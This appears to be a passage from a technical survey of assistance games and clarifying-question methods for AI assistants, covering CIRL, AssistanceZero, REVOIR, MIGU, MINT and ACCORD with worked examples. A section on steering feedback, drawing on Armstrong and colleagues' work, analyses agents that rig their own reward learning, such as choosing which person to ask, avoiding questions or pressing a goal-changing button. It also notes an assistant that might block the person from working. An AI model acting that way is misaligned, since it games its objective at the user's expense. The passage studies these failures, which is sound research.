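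The reason is easiest to see when the goal determines each of her moves. If the most likely move has probability p, the assistant misses the bonus with probability 1 − p. Her actual move gives the assistant at least −log₂ p bits of information about the goal, which is at least 1 − p. The assistant can gain at most H bits in total, so it misses at most H bonuses on average. That limit is three for eight equally likely folders and about ten for 1,000, however long the search takes.

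Fern and colleagues tested more general versions of the assistant with people playing two simple computer games, and on the task of finding folders on a computer. The assistant substantially reduced the users' work in all three. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that a more economical, purpose-built program could have solved each task, and they present generality as their model's advantage.

The state of the task can be hidden as well as the goal. Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati (2017), in *How to be Helpful?*, built a robot that helps a person assemble furniture by bringing parts and holding them steady. The robot can't observe how far the person has got or which kinds of help they prefer, so it plans over a belief about both. It can ask whether the person has finished a step, or move on once that is likely enough.

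### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In a hidden-goal MDP, the person is part of the environment and follows a fixed policy. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat her as a second decision-maker who can choose to teach. Their model, often called CIRL, is a game with these parts:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
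- a transition function T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R), where a^H is the person's action and a^R is the robot's
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that depends on a parameter θ
- a starting distribution over s and θ, and a discount factor

Only the person sees the reward parameter θ, which never changes. At each step, the person and the robot both see the state, act, and observe each other's action. They receive the same reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the objective has no explicit term for teaching or learning.

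Finding the best pair of policies is extremely hard in general games where players have private information. CIRL is easier because θ is the only private information. The game can be treated as a problem for a single coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that lists one action for every possible θ. The person takes the action listed for her own θ. Since the coordinator knows the rule, the person's action is evidence about θ. The coordinator therefore faces an ordinary POMDP with hidden state (s, θ), and there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

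However, the number of rules the coordinator can choose from grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. If the person has three actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this exponential factor without losing optimality. Because the person has full information, a planner can work out her action for each θ separately instead of searching through whole rules. Their method also works if she is not perfectly rational.

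Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show why a person should teach a robot. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She makes two items of her choice while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, and the robot then makes 90 staples. At θ = 0.49, all the staples together are worth 46.9. If she instead makes one of each item, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each. The total is then 51.

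For any θ, making one of each gives her a total of 51, and making two of her favourite item gives 92 times the larger of θ and 1 − θ. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). An expert who ignores the robot would do this only when θ is exactly 0.5. Averaged over all θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, so the example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but not that the loss is large.

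The difference was clearer in simulations on a grid with several sources of reward. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. An instructive demonstrator visited the other good places as well. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did significantly better after instructive demonstrations. The demonstrators were programs that knew how the robot learned, and real people usually don't know this.

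The optimal pair of policies also requires the person and the robot to agree on a strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in practice. Most later systems instead use a fixed model of the person and find the robot's best response to it.

### Working before the reward is known

Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, show that the assistance problem becomes a single-agent POMDP if the agent has a fixed response model for the person, because the agent is then the only decision-maker. The POMDP's hidden state is (s, θ), and the person's actions are observations.

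Reward learning is a special case of an assistance problem, with two separate phases. In the first, the agent can only ask questions, and it learns a reward function from the feedback. In the second, it acts without any further feedback, so it plans for the mean reward. If the agent can instead ask and act at any time, every two-phase plan is still possible, so the best plan can't get worse, as long as the response model is the same and the agent can compute the plan.

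In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie while the person is out and can't tell it which filling she wants. Every pie needs the same crust, so the robot makes the crust first and asks about the filling when she returns. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three equally likely fillings and the right pie is worth 10. The crust takes two steps, and asking and filling take one step each. The person returns after two steps, and γ = 0.9.

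| Plan | Steps | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Learn first, then act | Wait, wait, ask, crust, crust, fill | 5.9 |
| Assist | Crust, crust, ask, fill | 7.3 |
| Guess | Crust, crust, fill | 2.7 |

Cohn and colleagues' robot would also work on the crust, as its transient policy. But in their formulation, the robot's work can't affect when the person answers or what she reveals, as it can in an assistance problem. Shah and colleagues describe a robot that lets the person join in and watches which fruit she picks, so it never has to ask which she wants. It asks how to dispose of spoiled ingredients only if it finds some, whereas an agent that must learn the reward first has to ask in advance or risk not knowing.

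A reward-learning agent could narrow the gap by alternating between short periods of learning and acting. It still would not plan for the feedback it expects later, and that expected feedback is the reason to start the crust now. But assistance poses a harder planning problem and needs a response model that covers everything the person does, not only her answers.

### Building houses in Minecraft

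Most early assistance problems had only about ten possible reward functions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to a problem with about 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. The grid has 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine types of block. Each player can move, place a block or break one, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment.

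Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. (The printed reward formula has the opposite sign, but the text makes the intention clear.) If the assistant gives probability p to brick in an empty cell, placing a brick there has an expected reward of 2p − 1. This is 0.4 at p = 0.7 and negative when p is below 0.5, so the assistant needs a fairly accurate belief before it can help. Some work, such as digging out the foundations after the person has marked their outline, needs little information, but decorations need much more.

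The assistant can't list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, so a neural network with a memory of the game so far represents its belief. The network has four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block in each cell of the finished house
- the probability of each action that the person might take next
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a first suggestion for the assistant's own action

To choose an action, the assistant searches a tree of possible futures. At each simulated step, it picks its own action, draws the person's from the second output, and computes the new state. It then feeds the longer history back into the network to get an updated belief. The reward for the person's action uses the belief after that action, because what she does is evidence about the house. The reward for the assistant's action uses the belief before it, because the assistant chose it without any further knowledge of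 the house. When a simulation reaches a new history, the third output gives the value of everything after it.

Laidlaw and colleagues train the network on simulated games in which the true house is known. The first two outputs learn to predict the house and the person's actions, the third learns to predict the rewards that followed, and the fourth learns to imitate the result of the search.

The table compares this method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from rewards, without search. The results come from 1,000 games with houses not used in training. A network that imitates human players simulated the person.

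| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search during the game | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Almost every block an untrained assistant places is wrong, so PPO mainly learned to do nothing. The best PPO assistant received extra guidance towards correct blocks and was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous, because it might gain by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

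The last row shows that search matters during training but not afterwards, because by then the network has learned to imitate it. PPO still did poorly when it was also trained to predict the house, so AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't come only from seeing the true houses in training. In a smaller test, AssistanceZero without memory built nothing useful, as expected of an agent that can't keep track of the evidence.

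### Modelling the person and testing with people

The assistant also needs a good model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people playing 18 games, half of the games alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant, and compared several ways to model them. Two models that maximised reward built much faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. Networks trained to imitate the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, completing 41% of the house after ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. The best compromise was piKL, which uses the imitating network to guide a search for high reward. It completed 75% after ten minutes and predicted human actions almost as well as imitation alone.

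When Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with every other model of the person, those trained with the purely reward-maximising models did worst. They therefore used piKL to simulate the person when training their final assistant. Working with this simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained by supervised fine-tuning to imitate the experienced human assistant built only 2.9% and reduced the person's actions to 241, but it had only nine games with a human assistant to learn from, while the piKL-trained assistant could practise against a simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it is hard to judge a single action such as a step to the left.

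Sixteen people then played with the assistants. Each person built one house alone for practice, then built the same house four more times, once alone and once with each of three assistants, in varying order. They rated the assistants' helpfulness out of 5.

| Assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Experienced human player | 4.0 |

With AssistanceZero, participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest. It did this without being programmed to, because the broken blocks changed its belief about the height of the wall. But the participants were building an assigned house from a visible plan, so the study doesn't show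 how the assistant would perform with someone who is still deciding what they want.

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of optimal play. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for a repeated version of the problem, in which the person sees the state but the assistant sees only her actions. They measure success by "assistance regret", the gap between what the two earn together and what the best pair of policies would have earned. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) apply a similar decision-theoretic model to user interfaces. They separate the passive part of an interface, which responds predictably to the user, from an assistant that repeatedly rearranges it to help her.

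### When the response model is wrong

An agent in an assistance problem assumes its response model is correct. If the model is wrong, more evidence can make the agent more confident in the wrong reward function.

This can happen in the three-action problem, where A earns 10 under R1 and −10 under R2, B does the reverse, and C always earns 1. Suppose the agent uses the earlier response model, in which a person picks A about 65% of the time under R1 and 9% under R2, and the reverse for B. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of R1 by 7.4, and each choice of B divides them by the same factor. Suppose R2 is true, but A is easier to reach, so she often picks it out of habit. In 20 choices, she picks A ten times, B five times and C five times. If the agent started with even odds, it now puts the odds of R1 at about 22,000 to 1, so it will choose A and lose 10.

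The agent will also be slow to accept correction. If she tells it "R2", and it treats such statements as 80% reliable, each statement divides the odds against R2 by four. The agent will keep choosing A until she has said it eight times. An agent with the right model would be just as slow to change, but its confidence would be justified.

The person may also still be learning what she likes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a person learns which arms are good from the rewards she receives, while the agent sees only her choices. In simulations, an agent that modelled this learning could help most kinds of learner. An agent that assumed she already knew the best arm and only occasionally chose another by random mistake could leave her worse off than no help. One of its authors later wrote, in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, that the setting may be too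 simple to be interesting, but counted the need to model learning among the paper's main contributions.

Behaviour alone may not separate a person's reward function from her habits and biases, even if the agent treats the response model as uncertain and updates its beliefs about both from what she does. In the three-action problem, a person who usually chooses well under R1 picks A 65% of the time, and a person who is just as reliably drawn to the worse options under R2 picks it 68% of the time. The agent can judge which explanation is more plausible only by using its prior about how people choose.

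The agent can also check whether any of its candidate reward functions fits the person's choices. In the example above, R1 predicts that she would choose B fewer than two times in 20, but she chose it five times. An agent that noticed this could lower its confidence or ask for help, but Bayes' rule doesn't make it do so. The rule only compares the candidates with one another, so the agent can be almost certain of a reward function that fits badly if the others fit even worse. This also happens if the true reward function is missing from the list.

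The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tries to increase the person's empowerment, which is roughly how much influence her actions have over what happens later. It uses no candidate reward functions, so it can't be confidently wrong about her goal. But someone who wants one particular job done may gain little from having more options, and an assistant that doesn't infer her goal can't simply finish the job for her.

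### Steering the feedback

A second objection concerns agents whose actions affect the feedback they learn from. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. Becoming a banker earns 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor earns 1 under the doctor one. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can earn more by asking the mother. Even if asking her reduced the reward by 1 under both functions, the child would still ask her, because that would earn 9 rather than 1.

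They define a learning process by P(R | h), the probability that it assigns to reward function R after the complete history h. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

This formula judges each history by the reward function that the agent ends up with. The agent can therefore score well either by doing what the person wants or by ending up with a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that limit this:

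- A process is unriggable if no policy can change the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over what may happen. This must hold from every point in the history.
- A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's actions merely help it to discover those facts.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that changes the goal to losing. The probability that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will press the button, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

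Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small gridworld. The agent had to walk to a parent to ask, and it lost 0.1 reward with every step. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The table compares the ordinary agent with one whose reward function is fixed by what the mother would say, whether or not the agent asks her.

| What the agent knows | What the ordinary agent does | Value by its own measure | True value | Value for the second agent |
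|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother anyway, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing, and the parents may disagree | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Only that the parents agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent knows what answer it would hear but avoids asking. Until it asks, it values the money at half of 10.

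A correct Bayesian agent would not do this. Its posterior equals its prior on average whichever action it takes, so it can't expect to push its belief in a chosen direction. For this to rule out steering, three conditions have to hold:

1. The person's reward function is fixed before the agent acts, and nothing the agent does can change it.
2. The response model is correct for every way in which the agent might get an answer, including pressure and deception.
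3. The agent judges outcomes by that fixed reward function, and treats feedback only as evidence about it.

Under these conditions, the learning process is uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent in the three-action problem can ask a leading question that makes the person say "R1" 90% of the time, whichever function is true. If the agent knows this, it learns nothing from the answer and its belief in R1 stays at 0.5. If it wrongly treats the answer as 80% reliable, its belief in R1 rises to an average of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. An agent that could predict this rise could use the question to steer its own learning. Similarly, a Bayesian agent that was sure the correct answer was "doctor" would go straight to the doctor's job and have no reason to avoid the question.

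Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance removes the incentive to deceive people because the agent's reward depends on the true goal, not on people's approval. In their simulator, the first and third conditions hold by design, but the second doesn't hold exactly because the model of the person comes from 18 recorded games. Outside a simulator, the first condition is doubtful too. An assistant that works with someone for months may change what she wants, and the assistance model doesn't specify whether her old or new preferences should count.

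Armstrong and colleagues propose a different remedy, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a default policy, and the agent's reward function is the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but gains nothing by doing so. But it must work out what people would have written, which again requires a good model of them.

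They also point out that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, it will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable process has to be specified carefully in advance. The assistance formulation partly avoids this problem because the agent can treat a person's correction as further evidence about a fixed reward function instead of a change to the learning process, provided that this function is among its candidates.

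## Language-model agents that decide whether to ask

AssistanceZero learned its belief from simulated games in which every possible goal was a house. Users of a language-model assistant make requests in their own words, and nobody can list in advance everything they might want. Several recent systems therefore use the language model to suggest what users might mean and to predict how they would answer a question.

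*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation with a user as an assistance problem whose hidden state is the user's intent. For example, a user might ask who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. The assistant can name one actor, name both, or ask which film the user means. The paper's method, REVOIR, compares the expected value of asking with that of acting without asking.

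### Beliefs written in words

In REVOIR, each candidate intent is a piece of text. When the task is to answer a question, the assistant forms its belief as follows:

1. The language model proposes five interpretations of the request, each of which should imply a different answer. On later turns, it can keep or discard earlier ones.
2. It gives each interpretation a score from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the user's replies.
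3. The assistant divides the scores by their sum and uses the results as probabilities.

This is only loosely Bayesian. Bayes' rule uses the probability of each reply under each interpretation, but here the model scores how well the reply fits each interpretation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid the model's own sentence probabilities because these often depend on irrelevant features, such as typos and length. They describe the scores as log-likelihoods, but the last step doesn't treat them as such. If a reply confirms one interpretation (score 10) and is neutral about another (score 5), the interpretations get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, or odds of 2 to 1. Treating the scores as natural log-likelihoods would give odds of about 148 to 1.

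In household tasks, the intent is a profile of preferences, such as using non-dairy milk and serving drinks first. A joint belief gives one weight to each complete profile, while a factored belief splits the profile into components and updates each one independently. Ten yes-or-no preferences allow 1,024 profiles, so a joint belief with a handful of candidates leaves out almost all of them. A factored belief needs only ten probabilities, but it can't represent links between preferences, such as the fact that someone who avoids dairy milk probably avoids butter too.

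### Asking, acting and being corrected

The language model evaluates a question by simulating the user's replies. In the question-answering task, it proposes five questions and, for each one, writes the reply that a user with each of the five intents would give, for a total of 25 replies. For each reply, the assistant updates its belief, drafts the answer it would then give, and scores that answer against the interpretations. The value of asking is the average score, weighted by the belief, minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and replying. If this value is higher than the value of acting now, the assistant asks the question.

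Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the total expected reward after the reply, whereas EVOI is only the gain over acting now. The comparison between asking and acting now is myopic because it assumes that the assistant will act after one reply.

The user may also be able to correct a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.6 and the remake 0.4. Naming only the right actor scores 0.9, naming only the wrong one scores 0, and naming both scores 0.85. Each reply or correction the user has to make subtracts 0.1 from the score, and reading subtracts nothing.

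| Choice | Value if the answer is final | Value if the user can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Name Gwenn | 0.54 | 0.54 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.86 |
| Name both actors | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ask which film | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the assistant must either name Gwenn or ask, it should ask only when its answer is final. When the user can correct the answer, they will need to do so only 40% of the time, whereas they would always have to reply to a question.

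REVOIR approximates the probability of a correction as 1 minus the highest weight in the belief, whatever the answer is. This works when the agent names Gwenn but not when it names both actors. In the second case the user has no reason to correct the answer, but the formula still adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for a correction, which brings the total to 1.17, above the highest possible score. The approximation therefore overvalues cautious answers relative to questions.

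The cost function also does not penalize the interruption itself. The user sets a word budget for each message, and only words beyond it are penalized. With a budget of 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, a one-sentence question and a short reply incur no penalty.

### Results on ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on 380 cases built from 200 ambiguous questions. GPT-4o-mini both played the user and graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for assistants running on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. ReAct is a common prompting method in which the model writes a short thought before each action. The information-gain method works like REVOIR but optimizes for certainty about the user's intent instead of answer quality.

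| Method | Questions, final answer | Correctness | Questions and corrections, correctable answer | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until the belief is concentrated | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Information gain, smallest word budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
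| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Rephrase the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

With the smallest budget, REVOIR was about as accurate as ReAct and asked half as many questions, but used four times as many tokens. When users could correct the answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions at every budget. Its total of questions and corrections also fell, except at the smallest budget, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2. The information-gain method's total rose at every budget.

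The highest final-answer score, 0.564, came from a method that draws 20 ReAct responses at each step, takes a majority vote on whether to ask, and picks the best response. This method used about 74,000 tokens per conversation, compared with 21,500 for REVOIR at its largest budget. Many of the score differences between methods are only 0.01 or 0.02.

REVOIR's lead in accuracy was clearer with larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, its final answers were more accurate than those of every version of ReAct. Giving GPT-5.4-mini more time to reason under ReAct didn't reliably improve its answers, and at the higher reasoning settings the model asked very few questions.

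Asking wasn't always the best strategy. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, direct answers written with more than minimal reasoning outscored all the interactive methods, because the model often listed several interpretations. For the Santa question, it covered four versions of the film. These answers resemble action C in the three-action problem, which makes asking less valuable because it does reasonably well under either reward function. The grading didn't penalise length, so the scores don't show whether users would have preferred a short question to a long list.

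### Results in a simulated kitchen

The household test used ADAPT, a benchmark of simulated cooking tasks in which the user has hidden preferences. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could also ask questions while cooking. The penalty for each question was 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1.

Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% of preferences for the benchmark's "seen" users and 49.5% for its "unseen" users. These results were close to those of always asking, but REVOIR asked about an eleventh as many questions. When its prompt included the profiles of all the seen users, it reached 58.8% and 56.0%. A model fine-tuned to ask useful questions reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

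The correct profile was among the examples for the first of the two higher figures, which makes that result less impressive. The 56.0% for unseen users is a fairer measure of whether the assistant can apply what it knows about other people. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the baseline results from the benchmark's original paper instead of rerunning those methods.

The best version of REVOIR used a factored belief and updated the weights after each reply instead of recomputing them. Factoring helped a lot, but the joint belief still did well when the prompt contained examples.

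### MIGU's one-step decision

REVOIR needs many calls to a language model to evaluate one question. *MIGU* (Lu, Xiao and Hsu, 2026) uses a rule that takes much less computation, for a robot that has to work out which object a person means when she speaks and points. A model that processes images and text proposes candidate objects and gives each a confidence score. A geometric model calculates how likely the observed gesture would be if she meant each one. The robot multiplies each object's confidence score by this likelihood and rescales the results to get b(h), its belief that she means object h.

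It then keeps the most likely candidates until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and rescales again. It can ask one yes-or-no question about an attribute such as colour or position before it acts. If R is the reward for choosing the right object, the value of acting now is

V_exec(b) = R max_h b(h)

and the value of asking q first is

V_query(b, q) = −C(q) + Σ_y P(y | b, q) V_exec(b_y)

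where C(q) is the cost of the question as a positive number, y is the answer and b_y is the belief after it. The robot asks the best question if its value is higher than V_exec. This is a POMDP with a single decision, because the robot can't ask again.

The rule is simpler because MIGU assumes that the person always answers correctly. After "yes", the robot takes the most likely object that has the attribute, and after "no", the most likely one that lacks it. If these objects' current probabilities are p_yes and p_no, the value of asking is R(p_yes + p_no) − C(q). One of the two is already the robot's first choice, so asking is better than choosing immediately if R times the other's probability exceeds the cost C(q).

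In one of Lu and colleagues' trials, the two leading bottles had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41, or about 0.57 and 0.43 when rescaled to sum to 1. If, for illustration, R = 10 and C = 1, acting immediately is worth 5.7 and asking a question that separates the bottles is worth 10 − 1 = 9. With the same R, the robot should ask whenever C is below 4.3.

The rule treats a wrong choice as worth 0, no worse than doing nothing. If a mistake reduces reward by L, the threshold should use R + L in place of R. Dropping unlikely candidates can also hide a serious risk. If two objects have probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, the robot keeps only the first and never asks, even if R is 100 and asking reduces reward by only 1. Under the full rule, the question would be worth 8 before subtracting the penalty for asking.

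On 100 recorded instructions, MIGU's top choice was correct 83% of the time, compared with 51% for gestures alone and 46% for language and vision alone. In robot trials of eight tasks with three attempts each, allowing a question raised the number of successful plans from 20 to 22 out of 24 (83.3% to 91.7%).

### MINT's family of MDPs

MIGU assumes that the robot knows what to do once it has identified the object. Fang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *MINT*, study an agent that meets an unfamiliar object and doesn't know how it will affect the task. It might give a reward, impose a penalty or block the way. They represent this gap in knowledge as a family of MDPs,

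{M_φ : φ ∈ Φ}

where each description φ fixes the transitions and rewards, and Φ is the set of descriptions that are still possible. Each yes-or-no answer removes some of them. For example, the agent may first learn that the object affects rewards, then that its effect is positive, and then whether its value is in the upper half of the range. Three further questions that each halve this range would reduce it to an eighth.

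Before asking anything, the agent builds a tree of possible answers. At each node, a neural network estimates the average value of each action over Φ and how much that value varies. The agent extends the tree below the node only if

g ≤ λσ

where g is the difference in average value between the two best actions, σ is the standard deviation of the best action's value, and λ is a setting. With λ = 2 and σ = 0.1, it would stop at a node where g is 0.5, because more detail is unlikely to change the action. A language model then merges branches that lead to the same action and writes a question to distinguish the rest. Like the method of Lindner and colleagues, MINT looks for information that affects the choice of action. It doesn't weigh that information against the cost of a question, although the designer can set a limit on the number of questions.

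Fang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee is weaker than they suggest. They define the "return gap" as the difference between the optimal values of the true MDP and another possible MDP. This compares two agents that each know their own MDP. In the three-action problem, R1 and R2 both have an optimal value of 10, so the return gap is zero, but an agent that acts on the wrong one earns −10. A standard argument would limit the agent's loss if all the action values in the two MDPs were close, but the printed theorem doesn't include it.

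In a modified version of the game Pacman, MINT can be compared with another agent that asks for help:

| Method | Average return | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, without questions | 325.0 | 0 |
| Ask an expert for the best action when uncertain | 422.1 | 27.1 |
| MINT, limited questions | 411.1 | 3.8 |
| MINT | 434.9 | 6.8 |

The last three returns differ little relative to their standard deviations of 25 to 32, so MINT's main advantage is that it needed fewer questions. The questions also differed, since one agent asked for an action and the other asked about the object.

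In a simulated drone rescue, MINT found a hidden target in 95% of runs, while language models that planned on their own found it in at most 11%. Those models couldn't ask questions, so most of the gain may come from MINT's access to answers, which another language model with full knowledge of the environment provided.

### Telling a model to plan

These systems all calculate the value of information, or a substitute for it, outside the language model's normal reply. A simpler approach is to describe the calculation in a prompt.

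Yang, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations*, tested an assistant that questions simulated customers and then recommends a product. They gave GPT-4o one of three prompts. The simplest was just an instruction to ask questions. The "greedy" prompt was to ask whatever would eliminate the most products. The third was to plan as in a POMDP by keeping a belief about the customer, predicting how each answer would change it, and choosing the question with the highest expected value of information.

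The assistant had to ask ten questions and name its best recommendation after each. Over 60 runs, neither planning prompt reliably improved the recommendations. The POMDP prompt also produced no significant improvement across ten conversations in a row.

However, the POMDP prompt required the model to output only the question, so it couldn't write out the beliefs and values. The test therefore shows that describing the calculation isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a model would fail if it carried out the calculation in full. Better questions could have helped. In one example, the assistant repeatedly chose a product that scored 37.5 points out of 100 below the best one, but it found the best one when a person wrote the questions.

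*ACCORD* (2026) tests a prompt that makes the model state at every step whether it is uncertain about the user's preferences and whether it should raise this before acting. Five models each worked through 100 shopping and 100 travel-booking scenarios with a simulated user. The table compares this prompt with ordinary ReAct. The score is the share of preferences satisfied, and unfinished tasks score zero. The number of messages to the user covers only completed tasks.

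| Model | Shopping score | Messages | Travel score | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.464 → 0.394 | 4.6 → 10.2 | 0.583 → 0.078 | 3.7 → 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.640 → 0.605 | 1.3 → 4.1 | 0.802 → 0.440 | 4.7 → 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.619 → 0.629 | 1.8 → 1.5 | 0.630 → 0.651 | 2.1 → 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.665 → 0.693 | 3.2 → 2.3 | 0.650 → 0.633 | 2.0 → 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.711 → 0.715 | 2.2 → 3.8 | 0.810 → 0.816 | 4.5 → 7.5 |

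According to the paper, the prompt generally didn't change the models' behaviour, but this fits the two GPT models better than the others. Claude sent about two thirds more messages in the travel task but gained only 0.006, so the extra messages barely helped. Llama and DeepSeek often ran out of their 20 dialogue turns before finishing. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

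Some of the preferences were also hard to discover by asking. The simulated user revealed a "triggered" preference only if the assistant mentioned the relevant feature, such as a meal on a flight. In completed shopping tasks, Claude with ordinary ReAct satisfied 80% of the unstated but fixed preferences, but only 23% of the triggered ones. A standard belief over reward functions assumes that the preference already exists and that the agent can include it among the candidates. Here, the user doesn't know she cares about an option until the assistant shows it to her.

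### Stated probabilities and simulated users

MIGU applies Bayes' rule exactly when it updates its belief, but its initial belief comes from a model's confidence scores. Lu and colleagues didn't calibrate these scores, so objects with a score of 0.7 may not be correct about 70% of the time. They explain that calibration would require a very large dataset.

Errors in the probabilities can make the robot ask when it shouldn't or fail to ask when it should. Suppose R = 10 and asking a question reduces the reward by 2. If the robot assigns the two objects probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43 but the correct values are 0.9 and 0.1, it will ask, giving up 2 for information worth only 1. If it assigns 0.95 and 0.05 but the correct values are 0.6 and 0.4, it will rule out the second object and not ask a question worth 4.

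MIGU's results suggest that the robot gave a few correct targets almost no probability. Its top choice was correct 83% of the time, but its average negative log-likelihood was 1.17. If Lu and colleagues used natural logarithms, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct targets was only about 0.31.

Yang and colleagues measured GPT-4o's calibration by asking it how likely its recommendation was to be among the best. It was poorly calibrated in both the first and tenth conversations, with or without the POMDP prompt.

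In REVOIR, miscalibration also weakens the usual guarantee that EVOI is never negative, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate for their assistant. The guarantee requires that beliefs after the possible answers average to the original belief. Beliefs based on the language model's scores may not meet this requirement, so the assistant may assign value to a useless question or overlook a useful one.

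Forecasts of what users will say are another source of error. In REVOIR's tests, GPT-4o-mini played the user and a different model forecast the replies. But REVOIR forecast corrections using the same prompts as the simulated user, so its forecasts may fit the simulator better than they fit real people.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also made the simulated user give unhelpful replies, such as "I don't remember exactly", 20% of the time. REVOIR's forecasts didn't account for such replies, but it still gave the most accurate final answers with both Llama models. These replies contain almost no information about the user's intent, so they mainly waste a question. A confident but mistaken reply could do more harm by moving the agent's belief towards the wrong interpretation.

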